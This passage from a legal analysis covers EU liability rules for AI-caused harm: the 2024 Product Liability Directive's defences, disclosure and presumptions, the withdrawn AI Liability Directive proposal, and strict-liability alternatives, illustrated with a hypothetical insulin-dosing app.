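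Member states may keep existing rules that deny the defence, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of products, if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could try to introduce such a rule for AI.

Inside Privacy (2026) lists nine states that had chosen by June to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Baird (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany has an exception for genetic engineering. Some of these rules may still change. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having completed their legislation, with drafts in twelve other states. If Finland and Germany keep to their plans, the tenant could win a claim over an undiscoverable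 flaw in Helsinki but lose the same claim in Berlin.

### Is this really strict liability?

Critics say that the Directive's liability is not truly strict, because the tenant has to prove a defect and may then face the development-risk defence. Commentators associate this criticism with Hacker, who called the EU's approach to AI liability "half-hearted" in the title of a 2023 article. Mayrhofer (2023), in *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, also sees "some significant limitations" in an approach based on defects.

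Buiten places liability for defects between strict liability and negligence. If courts find defects readily, manufacturers pay for most accidents. If a defect is hard to prove, claimants are in much the same position as if they had to prove negligence.

Defenders of the defect requirement reply that manufacturers should not have to insure their customers against every loss. Driving carefully is often an easier way to prevent accidents than redesigning the car, and drivers have less reason to be careful if the manufacturer always pays. Buiten also cites a model by Dawid and Muehlheusser in which stricter liability slows the spread of autonomous vehicles and the overall improvement in their safety. The model assumes a monopoly producer, so it shows this could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is.

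The argument about careful users gets weaker as machines become more autonomous. The tenant could do little about a habit of the robot's that she had not noticed. Buiten points out that manufacturers may not fully control such a system either, and thinks users should bear some liability because they choose to use AI and benefit from it. But the tenant decides only whether to switch the robot on, while the manufacturer decides what it can learn and how thoroughly to test it.

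Durovic's balance between protection and innovation does not settle this dispute. By inference, his standard would count against a test that gave the tenant less protection from learned behaviour than from a faulty wheel, and his concern for innovation would count against liability so broad that it kept safer machines off the market. Courts can weigh both concerns when deciding what safety people are entitled to expect. The development-risk defence is harder to reconcile with his standard because it leaves injured people to bear the losses from undiscoverable dangers, which are more likely in a self-learning robot than in a kettle.

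## Who should have to prove what, and what was lost with the AI Liability Directive proposal?

Durovic has apparently published nothing on the burden of proof in AI cases or on access to a company's evidence. The stated purpose of the European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was to give people harmed by AI protection "equivalent" to that of people harmed without it, which is close to the standard in his *AI and Existing EU Consumer Law*. His standard seems to imply that claimants should get some help where the technology makes proof harder, but it does not settle how much.

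### Why opacity hurts claimants

In a hypothetical case, a woman with diabetes uses an app that recommends insulin doses based on her glucose readings and meals. After an update, the app starts recommending higher doses. Two days later she injects the recommended amount, her blood sugar drops dangerously low and she ends up in hospital. Her medical costs and lost earnings come to €40,000.

To find out whether the app was to blame, she needs to know which version was running, what data it received and what the old version would have recommended. The company has the logs and technical files. She also needs an expert to interpret them, and the fee could use up a good part of the €40,000. The European Commission warned in 2022 that high up-front costs and longer proceedings might deter victims from claiming.

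She may not even know whom to sue. The app's developer may have licensed the underlying model from a second firm, which trained it on data from a third. A faulty glucose sensor could also have led to the same dose. Bertolini describes causation in such cases as layered and costly to disentangle.

Part of her problem is secrecy, because the company has records she has not seen. The rest is opacity in the strict sense, since even with all the records nobody may be able to explain why the model raised the dose. A court can order a company to hand over its files, which addresses the secrecy but not the opacity.

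### The claim under the 1985 Directive

If the app was on the market before the new rules apply, the 1985 Directive governs her claim. Assuming the court accepts the app as a product, she has to prove the defect, her losses and the causal link. The 1985 Directive gives her no right to the company's records, so her access to them depends on national procedure. The company can suggest other causes, such as a skipped meal or unusual exercise. It can also argue that the defect arose with the update, after the app went on sale. Bertolini points out that few claims under the 1985 Directive reached court, and even fewer succeeded.

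A claimant could still win with circumstantial evidence. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15), decided on 21 June 2017, a French man had developed multiple sclerosis soon after being vaccinated against hepatitis B. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice held that a national court could infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence. This might include the short time between the injections and the first symptoms, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of reports of similar cases. But national law could not treat a fixed set of such facts as automatic proof, because the 1985 Directive put the burden of proof on the claimant.

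The woman could similarly point to years of stable blood sugar, the timing of the update and complaints from other users. The ruling allows judges to draw the inference but doesn't require them to, so two courts might decide differently on the same evidence.

### Getting the evidence under the 2024 Directive

The 2024 Directive leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but makes it easier to meet, partly by improving access to evidence.

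Under Article 9, a claimant who has gone to court can ask the judge to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The Directive does not define plausibility, but hospital records and screenshots of the doses before and after the update would probably be enough. The company may then have to produce its logs, its tests of the update and the complaints it received. It may also have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present technical material in a way that is easy to understand.

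The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider the company's trade secrets. It can protect them by releasing redacted documents or limiting who may see a file or attend a hearing. The company can also ask for evidence if it shows a need for it in its defence, so the woman might have to hand over her food diary.

Article 9 applies only once proceedings have begun. Unless national law lets the woman ask for evidence earlier, she has to risk the cost of suing before she knows what the records contain. The article also covers only evidence the defendant has. If she sues the app's developer alone, national law decides whether she can get any evidence from the firm that trained the model.

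### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 lets the court presume a defect in several situations, including when the company fails to disclose the evidence it owes under Article 9, or when the woman shows that the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. One example in the recitals is a product that lacks a logging function required by law, so a company cannot benefit from failing to keep records it was required to keep.

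An obvious malfunction also leads to a presumption of defect. The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An app that recommends fifty units of insulin to someone who usually takes five would probably qualify, but one that recommends seven would not, because an increase of that size might be good advice.

Once she has established a defect, the court must presume causation if her injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Dangerously low blood sugar is an expected result of advice to take too much insulin. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a defect that the court has only presumed counts as "established". If it does not, she would still have to prove causation in the ordinary way against a company that hides its records.

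Article 10(4) is the most important rule for opaque systems. It applies if, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume whatever she cannot prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a relevant factor, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue, but not prove, that her difficulties are excessive.

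How much this helps her depends partly on where she sues. The Directive does not define "likely", though the recitals contrast it with the usual national standard, which often requires a high degree of probability. A German court normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so the rule could make a big difference there. An Irish court asks only whether a fact is more probable than not, so Article 10(4) adds almost nothing in Ireland if "likely" means the same thing.

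The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It could show that the woman had entered a meal she never ate, or run her readings through both versions of the app and show that the update did not change the dose. It cannot run that test if the model keeps learning and the company did not save the version that advised her. Opacity then hurts the company, which loses because it cannot disprove the presumption.

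The legislators wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, but the rules may come close to doing so when a system's own maker cannot explain it. This seems fair to a claimant who had no say in which model the company used or what it recorded. It is harder on a small developer that builds on a larger firm's model and knows little more than the user about how that model works.

### The proposal's two tools

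For fault-based claims, Article 3 of the European Commission's proposal would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. A victim could have applied for an order before suing if she had asked the company for the evidence and it had refused. Once she had sued, the court could also have ordered firms she was not suing to disclose evidence that the defendant could not supply. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

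Under Article 4, courts would have presumed a link between a defendant's fault and the system's output if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. This would have helped a claimant who could prove that a developer used poor training data but not that the data led to a particular recommendation. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a failure to file paperwork would not have counted.

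Under the proposal, the insulin user would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the high dose, not a missed meal, put her in hospital. Her app would probably count as high-risk, so she could have relied only on breaches of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The presumption would not have applied if the company showed that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. She has less to prove under the 2024 Directive because she does not need to show fault.

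Her claim might not have qualified anyway. According to recital 15, the proposal did not need to cover harm caused by a human decision and act when the AI system had only given information or advice. Her app gave advice, and she injected the insulin herself. If the app had controlled a pump directly, this exclusion would not have applied.

Cristina Frattone criticises this exclusion in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) because people often rely on a system's assessment without checking it properly. She thinks courts could have narrowed the exclusion using *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a data protection case about credit scores. In that case, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a patient who simply follows the app's number has made little assessment of her own.

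### Claims that product liability does not reach

The proposal mattered more to people whom the 2024 Directive does not compensate. According to EUbusiness, the proposal would have applied to claims against anyone whose fault influenced the AI system, including a business that only used it. It would have covered any damage that national law recognises, including damage from discrimination or breaches of privacy, and both individuals and companies could have claimed.

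Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of discrimination in recruitment. Suppose a screening system gives a qualified woman a low score because its developer trained it on the records of mostly male employees. Recruitment systems are high-risk under the AI Act, so under the proposal she could have sought disclosure before suing. If the disclosed records showed a breach of the data quality rules, the court could have presumed that the breach caused her low score. If a human recruiter had made the final decision, the defendant would no doubt have cited recital 15.

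She has lost less against the employer than this suggests, because EU equality law already makes discrimination easier to prove. Once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Her difficulty is getting those facts. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer. Data protection law gives people some information about automated decisions, but Frattone notes that national courts have differed on how far trade secrets limit access. The proposed right to disclosure would have helped her most at this early stage.

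### The withdrawal

The proposal still seemed to be moving forward in early 2025. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that Axel Voss, the German MEP responsible for it, set out a timetable on 21 January for adopting it by February 2026. A six-week consultation began on 3 February, but the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal eight days later.

*Anhänge zum Arbeitsprogramm der Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annexes to the European Commission's work programme, gives the official reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Voss, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, accused it of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European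 regulation of AI. Frattone thinks that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal already had poor prospects.

Parliament was divided. Agence Europe reports that many MEPs criticised the withdrawal. But the committee on the internal market and consumer protection called the proposed directive premature and unnecessary in an opinion published in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It asked the lead committee, legal affairs, to propose rejecting the directive. The AI Act and the 2024 Directive had only recently been adopted, so there was a case for seeing how they worked first. That case is fairly strong for the insulin user, who has a claim under the 2024 Directive, but much weaker for the job applicant, who has none.

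IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states. The objection is surprising, since the Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to prevent such differences, and had estimated that preventing them would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market.

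She had a point, however, because the presumption would have operated within 27 national laws that define fault differently, and member states could have kept rules more favourable to claimants. Frattone observes that companies would still have needed advice on each country's law, and concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. But withdrawing the proposal does not reduce the differences between national laws.

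Others thought the proposal too narrow. A September 2024 study for Parliament recommended extending it to general-purpose AI and eventually replacing it with a regulation on liability for all software. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would have left less room for national variation. Covering all software could also have helped people harmed by simple programs that fall outside the legal definition of AI but are just as hard for an outsider to examine.

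The Commission approved the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive proposal on 16 July 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October. In April 2026, Parliament's page on the proposal still listed no successor.

### A single operator

Bertolini's study came out on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal. He expected that without an EU measure, member states would make their own rules, as Germany had already done with a law on automated driving. Yet he thought adopting the proposal unchanged would be even worse. Claimants would have had to prove so much before they could use the presumption that courts would probably have turned to more familiar national rules, and the directive would have made a better law harder to pass.

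Bertolini would have accepted a revised directive with a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems, but he prefers his single-operator scheme, in which whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use would compensate the victim. This operator would cover the risk through insurance and prices, and recover what it could from other firms in the supply chain. He finds no evidence that product liability has led companies to invest more in safety, so his argument rests mainly on compensating victims and reducing litigation costs.

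In 2020, Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission put the question off to a review five years after the directive took effect. In the Commission's public consultation, which drew 233 responses, consumer organisations, academic institutions and members of the public had strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses had considered strict liability disproportionate.

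Under Bertolini's scheme, the insulin user would not have to prove fault or a defect, or work out which of several firms had made the mistake. He believes this would make disclosure and presumptions largely redundant. That is too optimistic, because she would still have to show that the app's advice caused her collapse, and the company would still have the logs.

It may also be unclear who the operator is. If a clinic prescribes the app and monitors her doses, the clinic and the developer both have some control and benefit from the app. Bertolini suggests that the law could instead refer to the provider and the deployer, as the AI Act does, but then she would no longer have a single obvious defendant. Frattone warns that strict liability for everyone who uses a high-risk system, including people with no expertise, may be disproportionate.

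Cvetković (2025) treats opacity itself as a reason for strict liability in *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage*. This makes sense when the issue is proving fault or defect, since it is unreasonable to ask a patient to find a mistake inside a system that nobody can explain. But a patient who suffered the same injury from the same wrong dose would still have to prove a defect if the dose came from a simple, fully documented program.
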